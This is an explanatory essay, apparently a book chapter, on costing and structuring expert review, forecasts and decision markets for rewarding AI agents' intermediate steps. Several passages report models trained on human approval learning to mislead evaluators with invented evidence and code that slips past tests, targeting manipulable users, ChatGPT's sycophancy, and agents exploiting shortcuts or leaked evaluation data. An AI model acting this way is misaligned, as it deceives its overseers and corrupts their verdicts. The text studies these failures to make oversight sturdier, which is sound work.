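OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations, including nursing, law and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Additional experts from the same occupations graded the work on 220 of these tasks, and the published results are based on those grades.

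Each grader received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, then ranked the work and explained the ranking in writing. The researchers collected three outputs from each model for each task, and three graders compared every output with the human professional's work. The blinding was imperfect because some models' outputs had recognisable traits. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

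Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders took 109 minutes the first time they saw a task, which the researchers valued at $86 using median US wages. The professionals who did the tasks needed 404 minutes, worth $361, so grading took about a quarter as long as doing the work.

Comparing each of seven models nine times on each of 220 tasks takes 13,860 comparisons. DeepSeek's training run used about that many graded answers in 27 of its 10,400 updates.

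The researchers scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a clear preference count as half an agreement. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. An automated grader built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts, excluding 12 tasks it could not grade reliably. Two graders who picked a winner at random would average 50%.

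Both agreement rates were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. This is discouraging for training, because as an agent improves, experts will find more of its work hard to distinguish from a professional's.

GDPval's graders saw only finished work, not the steps behind it, and the tasks came with unusually complete instructions. The study therefore can't show whether experts agree more or less about single steps than about finished work. There is less to judge in a single design than in a complete booking system, but the reviewer has to predict how well the design will work, whereas someone grading a finished spreadsheet can check the totals.

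### What experts charge

GDPval's $86 for 109 minutes is about $47 an hour. Its researchers thought that median wages probably understated the market price of such experienced people, and the rates offered in 2026 are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives advertised rates for three professions. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a listing for financial advisers to audit how a model builds portfolios and plans retirement income. *AI Training Coding Jobs*, a page on the job board AITraining.jobs, gives the median of 221 advertised rates for coding and software evaluation on 5 December 2026.

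| Reviewer | Advertised hourly pay | Cost of a four-hour review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | up to $1,600 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $680 | PYMNTS |
| Financial adviser | $90–150 | $360–600 | InvestmentNews |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | up to $480 | PYMNTS |
| Coding evaluator, median listing | $60 | $240 | AITraining.jobs |

Pay varies greatly between platforms. Among roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median of $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another for law, medicine and finance combined. Different mixes of professions may explain part of the gap. Advertised rates also don't show how many hours of work people get.

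The developer pays more than the expert receives. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, pays its contractors 60–70% of its gross revenue, according to an estimate by the research company Sacra. At that margin, half a day on step 40 would cost the developer roughly $340 to $800, depending on whether the engineer earns $60 or $120 an hour. Reviewing all 300 steps would cost about $100,000 to $240,000 per attempt, and a group of 16 attempts would cost $1.6 million to $3.8 million.

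### The size of the market

Mercor's figures give some idea of how much expert time is for sale. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to its co-chief executive Brendan Foody. In May, *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) put its payments at over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 experts active each week as contractors. Mercor now says it pays $4 million a day, at an average of more than $95 an hour. *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions a reported average of $110 an hour in October.

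The company counts more than five million experts in its network, but far fewer are working at any one time. The May figures come to about $470 per active contractor per week, or roughly five hours of work at $95 an hour. Most of these contractors evidently do the work on the side or wait for projects, so it may be hard to keep the same engineer on one agent's training for months.

At $95 an hour, $4 million buys about 42,000 hours, enough for about 10,500 half-day reviews. If every expert on Mercor did only these reviews, they would need about 500 days to match the number of answers DeepSeek's program graded in one training run. Expert review at this depth can therefore supply thousands of judgements for one project, or perhaps tens of thousands for a very rich developer.

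Foody (2026) confirms in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. Mercor has become an example of a company that spends more on AI than on people, but the comparison apparently leaves out pay for its experts, who are contractors. Mercor pays them $4 million a day, or nearly $1.5 billion a year. If its 400 or so employees earned $300,000 each on average, it would spend about $360 million a year on inference, far less than it pays experts.

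### When experts disagree

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. Suppose every GDPval comparison had a right answer and each expert found it with the same probability a, independently of the others. Two experts would then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 70.8% when a is about 82%. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time and cost three times as much as one expert's judgment.

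The agent can still learn to favour better designs despite errors of this kind, but training needs more judgements. If each judgement has an 18% chance of being wrong, the average measured difference between a good design and a bad one shrinks to about 65% of its true size, and the developer needs roughly 2.4 times as many judgements to detect it. That adds a lot of expert time when each judgement takes half a day.

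Other disagreements have no right answer, so taking a vote can't settle who is correct. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A grader who cares most about presentation and one who cares most about correct figures can rank the same two documents in opposite orders without either making a mistake. A ranking alone doesn't show why a grader preferred one document, but GDPval's graders also explained their choices in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these explanations by type of reason and found that models lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions.

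The hospital's database raises the same difficulty. One engineer may prefer the design that overwrites old bookings because the hospital's two technicians could maintain it, while another may prefer to keep every booking change because hospitals often need old records. If training averages their scores, the agent learns to satisfy a mixture of their preferences. If the developer first asks the hospital how it weighs maintenance against records and writes the answer into the rubric, the engineers only have to judge how well each design meets the rubric.

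A second expert can also disagree with the first. GDPval asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were on tasks where it had lost to the human professional. In about 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better. Only about 3% of the failures were rated catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A developer who treated every loss as bad work would therefore penalise a good deal of work that was acceptable or better.

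### When the expert is wrong

Experts can also agree on a wrong verdict. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and compared their answers with physicists' solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but a closer look showed that the errors were in the physicists' solutions.

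Experts' mistakes matter more as the agent improves. Suppose an engineer catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly faults 5% of good ones. If half of the agent's steps are bad, only about 5% of her negative verdicts are wrong. If the agent improves until 2% of its steps are bad, then out of 1,000 steps she correctly faults 18 and wrongly faults 49. Her skill hasn't changed, but 73% of her negative verdicts are now wrong, and training on them would mostly teach the agent to avoid good steps.

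This suggests rechecking negative verdicts on a strong agent's work before using them in training. In the physics case, someone could settle the matter by redoing the calculation correctly. A dispute over a database design can't be settled that way, but the engineer can write down the specific failure she expects, such as "a rescheduled patient will have no original date", so that a colleague can test it. If she can't name a failure, the developer might attribute her low rating to unfamiliarity and give it less weight.

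Redoing the review won't help if the whole profession shares the mistake, as may have happened with AlphaGo's Move 37.

### Agents that learn to persuade

The errors considered so far don't depend on the agent, but training can create more errors by rewarding whatever gets past the reviewer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. They tested models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

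After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators approved more of their answers. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. They also wrote code that was harder to read, and faulty programs that passed the tests an evaluator would think to run. The researchers had not set out to train models to deceive, and the behavior arose from ordinary training for human approval.

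The models are from 2024 and the evaluators had minutes, so the sizes of these effects don't apply to an engineer with half a day. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) later found the same tendency in models trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else normally. If one engineer in a large pool approves any design that comes with a confident explanation, an agent that can tell who is reviewing could learn to save its bad designs for that engineer.

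In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* says that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its quantitative evaluations and user trials looked good. The slow judgements of a few testers were better than the quick judgements of many users, and the company gave them too little weight.

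MONA does not remove this problem. At step 40, the agent is most likely to persuade the engineer through the explanation that comes with the design. She could examine the files and write down a provisional judgment before reading the explanation, then note what changed her mind. She should also base her tests on the hospital's needs rather than on the agent's account of what it has built, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained did best on the checks people usually make.

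Having few expert verdicts may help keep an agent from learning to exploit reviewers' blind spots, because a few thousand verdicts offer far less material for discovering those blind spots than millions of quick ratings do. The developer loses this protection if it trains a model to imitate the experts and lets the agent earn rewards from that model without limit.

### Reviewers who stop checking

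An engineer short of time may ask an AI assistant to examine the design first. The assistant's notes can help her find faults, but if they are nearly always right, she gains little by checking them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse this problem mathematically. Suppose the assistant is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The final verdict is then right with probability

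1 − p·(1 − q(e))

If the developer pays R for each right verdict and effort costs the reviewer c(e), a reviewer who cares only about money increases her effort until

R·p·q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and c′(e) is the burden of that extra effort. Each time p halves, R has to double to keep her effort the same.

For example, suppose a proper check takes half a day, which the engineer values at $240, and would certainly reveal any error. If the assistant is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises her chance of a right verdict by 10 percentage points, so the developer must pay at least $2,400 per right verdict to make the check worth her time. If the assistant is wrong in 1% of cases, the figure is $24,000. The developer would pay this on nearly every review, including all those the assistant got right without her.

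Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other doesn't solve this, since two people who both copy the assistant will agree. Random spot checks don't solve it either. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that bases pay only on the accuracy of verdicts and pays more for greater accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p.

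Their remedy is to plant errors. In a random share ρ of reviews, the developer makes the assistant give a wrong answer that the developer knows to be wrong, and pays a bonus b if the reviewer corrects it. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the condition becomes

ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

With planted errors, the reviewer's incentive to check doesn't depend on how often the assistant makes mistakes on its own. In the hospital example, the developer could plant an error in one review in ten and pay the engineer $2,400 for finding it. She can't tell which reviews contain a planted error, so checking any review earns her $240 on average, the value of her half-day. This costs the developer about $240 per review on average, however good the assistant becomes.

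For step 40, a planted error might be a note from the assistant approving an overwriting design. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the assistant's output or reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Invented errors are easy to produce but may look artificial, and a reviewer who learns to spot them could check only those and approve the rest without review. Real mistakes look natural, but the developer needs a collection of them. The developer should either leave planted examples out of training or label them with the verdict already known.

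The theory assumes that reviewers know the error rates and calculate their own interest, but few engineers do so exactly. Many also care about doing the job well, so real effort probably falls more slowly than the model predicts. A bonus can make reviewers more attentive but can't supply knowledge they lack, so an engineer who has never heard of waiting-time reports may check the design carefully and still approve it.

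Experts on the large platforms face different incentives, because many are paid by the hour under close supervision. Workers told 凤凰网 that monitoring software recorded their activity and prompted them to confirm they were working whenever they stopped typing for a few minutes. Almost all described projects whose demands grew while the time limits and pay shrank. One retail specialist's limit for a task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began switching off the monitoring software and secretly using chatbots, although the data companies forbid it.

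She was writing problems meant to defeat a model, but reviewers face the same pressure. Software that counts ten minutes without typing as idle time will penalise an engineer for thinking about a database, and a shrinking time limit gives reviewers a reason to accept the assistant's notes without checking them. A developer who pays for slow judgement has to make sure that the supplier gives reviewers enough time. The developer could test this by planting errors, which reviewers would start to miss if they no longer had time to check.

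### Turning comments into metrics

Half a day of review is easier to justify if its result applies to more than one attempt. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns people's open-ended comments on agents into metrics that a judge model can apply to new work. A language model splits each comment into separate points and matches each point to the behaviour it describes. Another model groups similar behaviours, both praised and criticised, into metrics, and writes a definition for each with examples of good and bad behaviour. The judge model then marks new trajectories +1, −1 or "not applicable" on each metric.

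For the hospital job, the engineer's comment about lost booking dates might be combined with comments from other projects about deleted logs and overwritten files to form a metric such as "keeps information that users may need later". This metric could catch a related mistake in a payroll system that the engineer never saw.

The researchers check a set of metrics by measuring its coverage, the share of points people made that match a judgement by the judge model. They also measure the share of the judge model's findings that nobody had mentioned, and look for a set with high coverage and few of these extra findings. Six to ten metrics were usually enough. The best coverage ranged from 60% in a social simulation to 88% on two sets of web-browsing tasks, and it fell by less than 5% on comments not used to write the metrics. Removing the examples cut coverage by up to 30% in one environment.

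The metrics also raised an agent's performance in a difficult text-based puzzle game by over 20% in three rounds, using human comments on only 18 trajectories per round. Each comment took less than five minutes, so the three rounds required under five hours of human time.

For most of the environments, five of the researchers wrote the comments themselves, and each comment covered a whole trajectory, so these were not the kind of expert reviews needed at step 40. Zhu and colleagues expect comments on specific steps to make it easier to match points to behaviour, but left this for later work. The method loses between 12% and 40% of the points people make, so it could also drop the one remark that took the engineer half a day to arrive at. A developer could guard against this by adding her most important criteria by hand.

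### Turning comments into hints

A critique can also show the agent what to do differently. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of coaching in which an expert reads an agent's attempts, identifies a type of mistake and writes a short hint to prevent it. A script or a language model then searches the stored trajectories for every step where the mistake occurs. The agent retries each of these steps with the hint, and is then trained to act the same way without it.

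In one of their examples, an agent had to list the institutions behind a research paper and forgot to remove duplicates. When given the hint "Remember to remove duplicate institutions", it wrote a corrected program at that step. For step 40, the hint might be "Keep the original date when an appointment moves". The engineer writes this hint once, and the software applies it to every attempt in which the agent made the same choice.

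The expert's hint provides much more information for training than a score. The update compares the agent's probabilities for every token of the new action with and without the hint, so the agent learns both that the old design was bad and what a better one looks like. The expert doesn't have to build the better design, but the agent must be able to build it once it has the hint. Otherwise, the agent will learn to imitate its own poor attempt.

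Alakuijala and colleagues tested the method with an agent built from Meta's Llama 3, on tasks that involved searching databases, using tools and answering questions. After a few rounds of coaching, the agent outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two stronger models of the time. It also made fewer mistakes than a version that had the hints for all tasks in its instructions, and after three rounds it did better than versions that received only the hints for the task at hand.

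In one of the two benchmarks, every question template appeared in both the training and the test tasks. The results there show that hints can teach an agent to handle familiar kinds of question, but they are weaker evidence that hints help with new kinds. For example, an agent that has learned to keep original appointment dates may still overwrite the old prices in a billing system, unless the expert words the hint more broadly or reviews the billing system's design too.

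## Research projects, forecasts and prediction markets

In half a day, an engineer can find out that a database loses the original booking dates, but not how it will perform with five years of appointments in it. Nobody can look up whether the health authority will change its reporting rules next spring. Farquhar and colleagues name three higher-effort sources of approval that could help with such questions: a research project, a forecasting exercise or tournament, and a prediction market. They tested none of them, and there appears to be no published training run that used any of them to judge an agent's steps on a long task. The evidence on the accuracy of these sources comes from studies of research ideas, conference papers and small experiments.

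### A research project on step 40

The developer first has to turn the step into a question that a team can answer, such as whether a system built on this design will let the hospital run its clinics and file its required reports for the next five years. "Is this a good design?" is too vague. The team sees the same material as the half-day reviewer.

A thorough project might look like this, with rough estimates of the hours:

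| Stage | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agree on the question and the tests before opening the agent's files | 8 |
| Documents and literature | Read the reporting rules, interview the records office, look up how other hospitals store changed bookings | 32 |
| Prototype | Build small versions of the overwriting design and of one that keeps every change | 48 |
| Load test | Fill both with five years of simulated bookings and time the searches | 16 |
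| Report | Write up the findings and have an outside engineer check them | 16 |

The total is 120 hours, or about two weeks for three engineers if they have to wait for interviews. At the earlier estimate of $340 to $800 for half a day, which includes pay and the supplier's margin, the project would cost $10,000 to $24,000. Investigating all 300 steps this way would cost $3 million to $7 million per attempt.

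After the first 40 hours, the team would already know that the hospital's reports need the original dates and that the overwriting design destroys them. The prototype and load test are more useful for evaluating the alternative, a database that keeps every change. Such a database grows faster, and if searches take several seconds by the third year, the agent may have had a good reason to avoid it. So the developer should let the team stop once it has enough evidence to rate the design, and pay for the later stages only if they could change the rating.

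### When a test becomes outcome feedback

Approval must not depend on what the agent achieves later. Reading the reporting rules is clearly allowed. Moving one test booking in the design as it stands also seems safe, since it shows only the immediate result of the step. Building a prototype is harder to judge because the team has to write some of the code that would come after step 40. This starts to resemble having an evaluator finish the job in a simulator, which the MONA paper ranks fourth of six for safety.

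The important factor is how much the agent can influence the result. If the team rebuilds the design from its description and tests it on its own bookings, the agent can influence the result only through the design. If the team runs the agent's files, those files may contain a shortcut, such as a setting that skips slow checks whenever the data look artificial. If the team has a copy of the agent finish the booking pages and then scores the finished system, the test is outcome feedback, no matter how many researchers take part. In the loan experiment, this kind of arrangement brought back the nationality hack.

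The developer should also keep the team's measurements out of the reward formula. The team can time a search at 0.3 seconds and give its opinion that this is adequate, but a script that converted search times into reward would make search time a target for the agent.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed changes to the code for training language models. An automated system ran each proposal as an experiment and used the measured performance as the reward, giving zero to proposals whose code failed. On one task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best proposal in each round got no better. On the other task, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of 128 near the end. The model had learned to avoid complicated ideas because they failed more often. A model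 would learn the same thing from a research team that gave zero to every design it couldn't build.

These experiments needed 256 graphics processors at once for the first task and 1,024 for the second. The researchers also had to lock the evaluation code, because during development some proposals let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

### Ideas before and after execution

A project costs about thirty times as much as a half-day review, so it has to change the verdict fairly often to be worth the money. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how often this happens for ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Experts had already rated the ideas on paper. Human researchers wrote some of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the rest.

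In the study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea and had three months to carry it out, without knowing where the idea came from. They spent 103 hours on average. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, that comes to about $2,660 each, before computing costs. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas. Each project got four or five reviews, which took 52.5 minutes on average and paid $50 each.

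| Average score out of 10 | On paper | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up scoring below the human ideas, although with so few projects this difference was not statistically significant. Their scores fell more than those of the human ideas, and the gap between the two declines was significant on all four measures used in both rounds of review.

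An idea's overall score before execution also did little to predict its score afterward. The correlation was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With 24 ideas in one group and 19 in the other, the margins of error are about 0.4 to 0.5 either way, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. When they had only the written ideas, many reviewers assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. After execution, they could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. The researchers who carried out the ideas had changed about three details in each, such as the dataset, but never the central method. In six AI ideas, they used automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human raters, and excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

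An agent trained on the ratings given before the projects were carried out would have learned to write ideas like the AI system's, which looked better than they were. The same could happen with database designs, though a design is more fully specified than a research proposal. A developer could commission projects for a small random sample of steps to check how far to trust the half-day ratings. It would have to budget for some projects that never finish, since 23 of the 66 people who started in the study by Si and colleagues dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons.

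### Two committees and the same papers

A second team might reach a different verdict from the first. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

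| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The verdicts were better than chance but not by much. The 2021 total includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Among the other 764 papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Some disagreements were over borderline papers. Disagreement in 2021 falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if two verdicts also count as consistent when either committee marked its decision as close to the other's. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

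*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) covers a second conference, ICLR, using 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. Only one committee had judged each paper, so Huang used the spread of reviewers' scores to estimate how often a second committee would have disagreed. The estimate was 20–25%, with no robust trend over the years. It may be slightly low, because the same method, with four reviewers per paper, gives 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS papers that were not withdrawn, when the actual rate was 26.6%.

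The committees had the most trouble identifying the best papers. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists. By contrast, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they counted citations after seven years. The committee's scores correlated significantly with citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. If the same is true of research teams that judge an agent, their verdicts are safer to use for penalising bad steps than for rewarding one design as exceptional.

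Papers are probably harder to agree on than databases. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in calibrated review scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share, and they point to subjective criteria such as novelty. Two teams that both read the reporting rules should agree that the overwriting design loses a required date, though they may disagree on how much that matters compared with easy maintenance. Agreement alone is also little evidence of good judgment. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would be perfectly consistent.

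### Scoring a forecast

If the rules are about to change, a research project can't settle whether the hospital will need old booking dates, but the developer can ask several people how probable it is. The question has to be precise enough to settle later, such as "Within a year of delivery, will the hospital need the original date of a rescheduled appointment?"

Forecasters need a reason to report what they really believe, and a *strictly proper scoring rule* provides one. The best known is the Brier score, (q − x)², where q is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is b, the expected score for reporting q is

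b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when q = b. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. The simpler penalty |q − x| would not work, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

The developer can then turn the forecast into approval. Suppose an engineer rates the overwriting design at 0.9 if the hospital never needs the dates and 0.1 if it does. With a 70% chance that it will need them, the approval is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. A design that keeps every change might get 0.7 in either case. This way, forecasters estimate how likely each outcome is, while the engineer decides how much it matters.

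Twenty forecasters who each spend two hours on a question would cost $3,800 at Mercor's average of $95 an hour. The developer would have their answers within days but couldn't score them for a year. Training could start before the scores arrive, but the developer wouldn't yet know which forecasters to listen to. In a tournament, many forecasters answer the same series of questions and compete for prizes. A single prize for first place would undo the scoring rule's incentive to forecast honestly, because an extreme forecast has a better chance of finishing first, so it is better to pay everyone according to their scores.

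### How accurate forecasters are

Human experts did badly in a test of a closely related skill. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed them pairs of AI research ideas and asked which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each pair, spending 9.1 minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Accuracy was only 60.0% even when counting just the best-performing expert on each topic, picked with hindsight.

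Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would each match the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. Agreement among a panel of forecasters is therefore a poor measure of how much they know.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 29 of the 45, and its accuracy was 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on unpublished ideas. Without this training, the leading models of early 2025 did no better than guessing. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on similar comparisons, and it reached 77.1%.

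More recent models can forecast without special training. *rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) gave six of them recent NLP papers and asked for small follow-up experiments. The models proposed 415 experiments, each with a numerical threshold for a positive result and a probability of reaching it. Fresh copies of two of the six models then attempted every experiment. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for always predicting the base rate of positive results.

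| Forecaster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts (Wen and colleagues) | Better of two ideas, 45 pairs | 48.9% right |
| Specially trained GPT-4.1 (Wen and colleagues) | Same 45 pairs | 64.4% right |
| Specially trained small model (Mule and colleagues) | Better of two ideas | 77.1% right |
| Six models on their own experiments (Kanke) | Will the result pass the threshold? | Brier score 0.192 |
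| Average of six models (Kanke) | Same experiments | Brier score 0.179 |

The percentages come from different sets of pairs, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. The average of six models' forecasts did better than the models that had designed the experiments, and as well as the best single forecaster. Averaging also doesn't require knowing in advance which forecaster is best. More research doesn't always improve a forecast. The models that designed the experiments had read code and searched the literature before forecasting the results, but fresh copies that saw only the paper and the experiment descriptions did about as well.

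In Kanke's study, proposing and running five experiments cost $15 on average for a single agent and $24 for a team of agents. When a test costs a few dollars and takes minutes, running it makes more sense than predicting its result. Forecasts are more useful for a question like the hospital's, where the answer takes a year. None of these studies tested that kind of question, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

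People with a stake in the answer are especially unreliable forecasters. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that authors who submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, when about 26% were accepted. People asked about the process as a whole came much closer. A week before the results of the 2014 experiment, the median forecast on an online forecasting platform was that about 30% of papers would get inconsistent decisions, and the actual share was 25.9%.

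The wording of a question also matters, because a forecaster can correctly predict whether an event will happen while telling the developer little about whether the step was good. Kanke describes four experiments that tested the same idea and, according to all three AI reviewers, supported it. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Across the study, half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive.

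### Prices as forecasts

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance. A question about one database design would attract few traders, so the developer would need an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and pays traders for making it more accurate.

One version pays each trader the improvement in the Brier score multiplied by a fixed stake. Suppose the stake is $10,000 and the price starts at 50%. A trader who moves the price to 70% gains $1,600 if the event happens, because the score improves from 0.25 to 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.25 to 0.49 and the trader loses $2,400. A trader who believes the probability is 70% therefore expects to make $400. The developer can lose at most $2,500, which it pays if the final price is 100% and the event happens,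 or 0% and it doesn't.

That sum also limits how much research the market can pay for. Suppose a trader could settle the question with 40 hours of work worth $4,800. The reward for moving the price from 50% to certainty is only $2,500, so the trader would lose money by doing the work. To cover the cost, the developer would have to raise the stake to $19,200, which would raise its possible loss to $4,800. Two traders who did the same research would also have to share one reward, and the slower one might get nothing.

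A prediction market is more worthwhile when somebody already knows the answer. A clerk in the hospital's records office may know the reporting rules and could correct the market price in five minutes. The developer doesn't need to know that this clerk exists, whereas with a research team it would have to commission the right people.

### Bets on actions that nobody takes

At step 40 the developer wants to compare two designs, which is what a *decision market* is for. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes a process in which the organiser runs a prediction market for each alternative, uses the results to choose one, and later observes what happens. Traders in one market would predict whether the hospital will file its first waiting-time report on time if the agent uses the overwriting design, and traders in the other would predict the same for the design that keeps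 every change.

If the agent uses only one design, nobody finds out how the other would have done. Markets usually handle this by cancelling all trades on the untaken action and refunding the money, but then traders lose no money on a false price for that action. Suppose the keeping design is correctly priced at 80%, while the overwriting design is priced at 50% and one trader knows that its real chance is 20%. That trader earns nothing by correcting the price, because the developer will choose the keeping design and cancel the trade.

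But if this trader acts last, they can profit by pushing the keeping design down to 10% and the overwriting design to its true 20%. The developer then picks the overwriting design, so the market refunds the false trade, and the true one earns (0.5 − 0.2)² × $10,000 = $900 on average. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's general result that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can gain by causing a worse one.

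Prices can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose traders expect the developer to choose the overwriting design only after learning that the hospital files no reports. Bets on that design then count only in cases where overwriting does no harm, so the design's price should be high. That price is a correct forecast for those cases but a bad reason to choose overwriting in general.

One remedy is to choose the action at random, with every action having some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that this can restore honest incentives, and that the best-looking action can still get most of the probability. Suppose the developer takes the favoured design 95% of the time and the other design 5% of the time, and divides each payment by the probability of the action taken. If the overwriting design is the unlikely choice, the correction to its forecast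 pays twenty times as much, one time in twenty, so it is still worth $900 on average. Pushing the forecast for the keeping design from 80% to 10% costs (0.8 − 0.1)² × $10,000 = $4,900 on average, so the manipulation is no longer profitable.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out the drawback that the organiser must sometimes take an action with a worse forecast. The payments also become harder to finance. A developer who risked $2,500 on a market must be ready to pay $50,000 if the action with a 5% chance is chosen.

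Taking the worse action does no harm in a training sandbox. The developer can even try both designs, though each trial requires finishing the system and simulating the hospital's first year. The results should be used only to pay the traders. The approval given to the agent must be based on the price before the trial starts, or the market becomes an indirect form of outcome feedback.

*Proxy Forecasting* proposes avoiding random choices by having forecasters predict an observable substitute for each action's consequences, so that their scores no longer depend on the decision. For step 40, they could predict whether the health authority will require original booking dates next year. That question has an answer whichever design the agent uses, and the engineer can work out what the answer means for each design.

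Decision markets have been used in machine learning at least once. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies them to problems in which several learners advise on one choice at a time. These problems have no long chain of later actions, so the paper doesn't test whether a market can evaluate a single step in a long task, such as step 40 of 300.

### Markets that settle without an outcome

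Some questions never get a clear answer, and others get one too late. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices.

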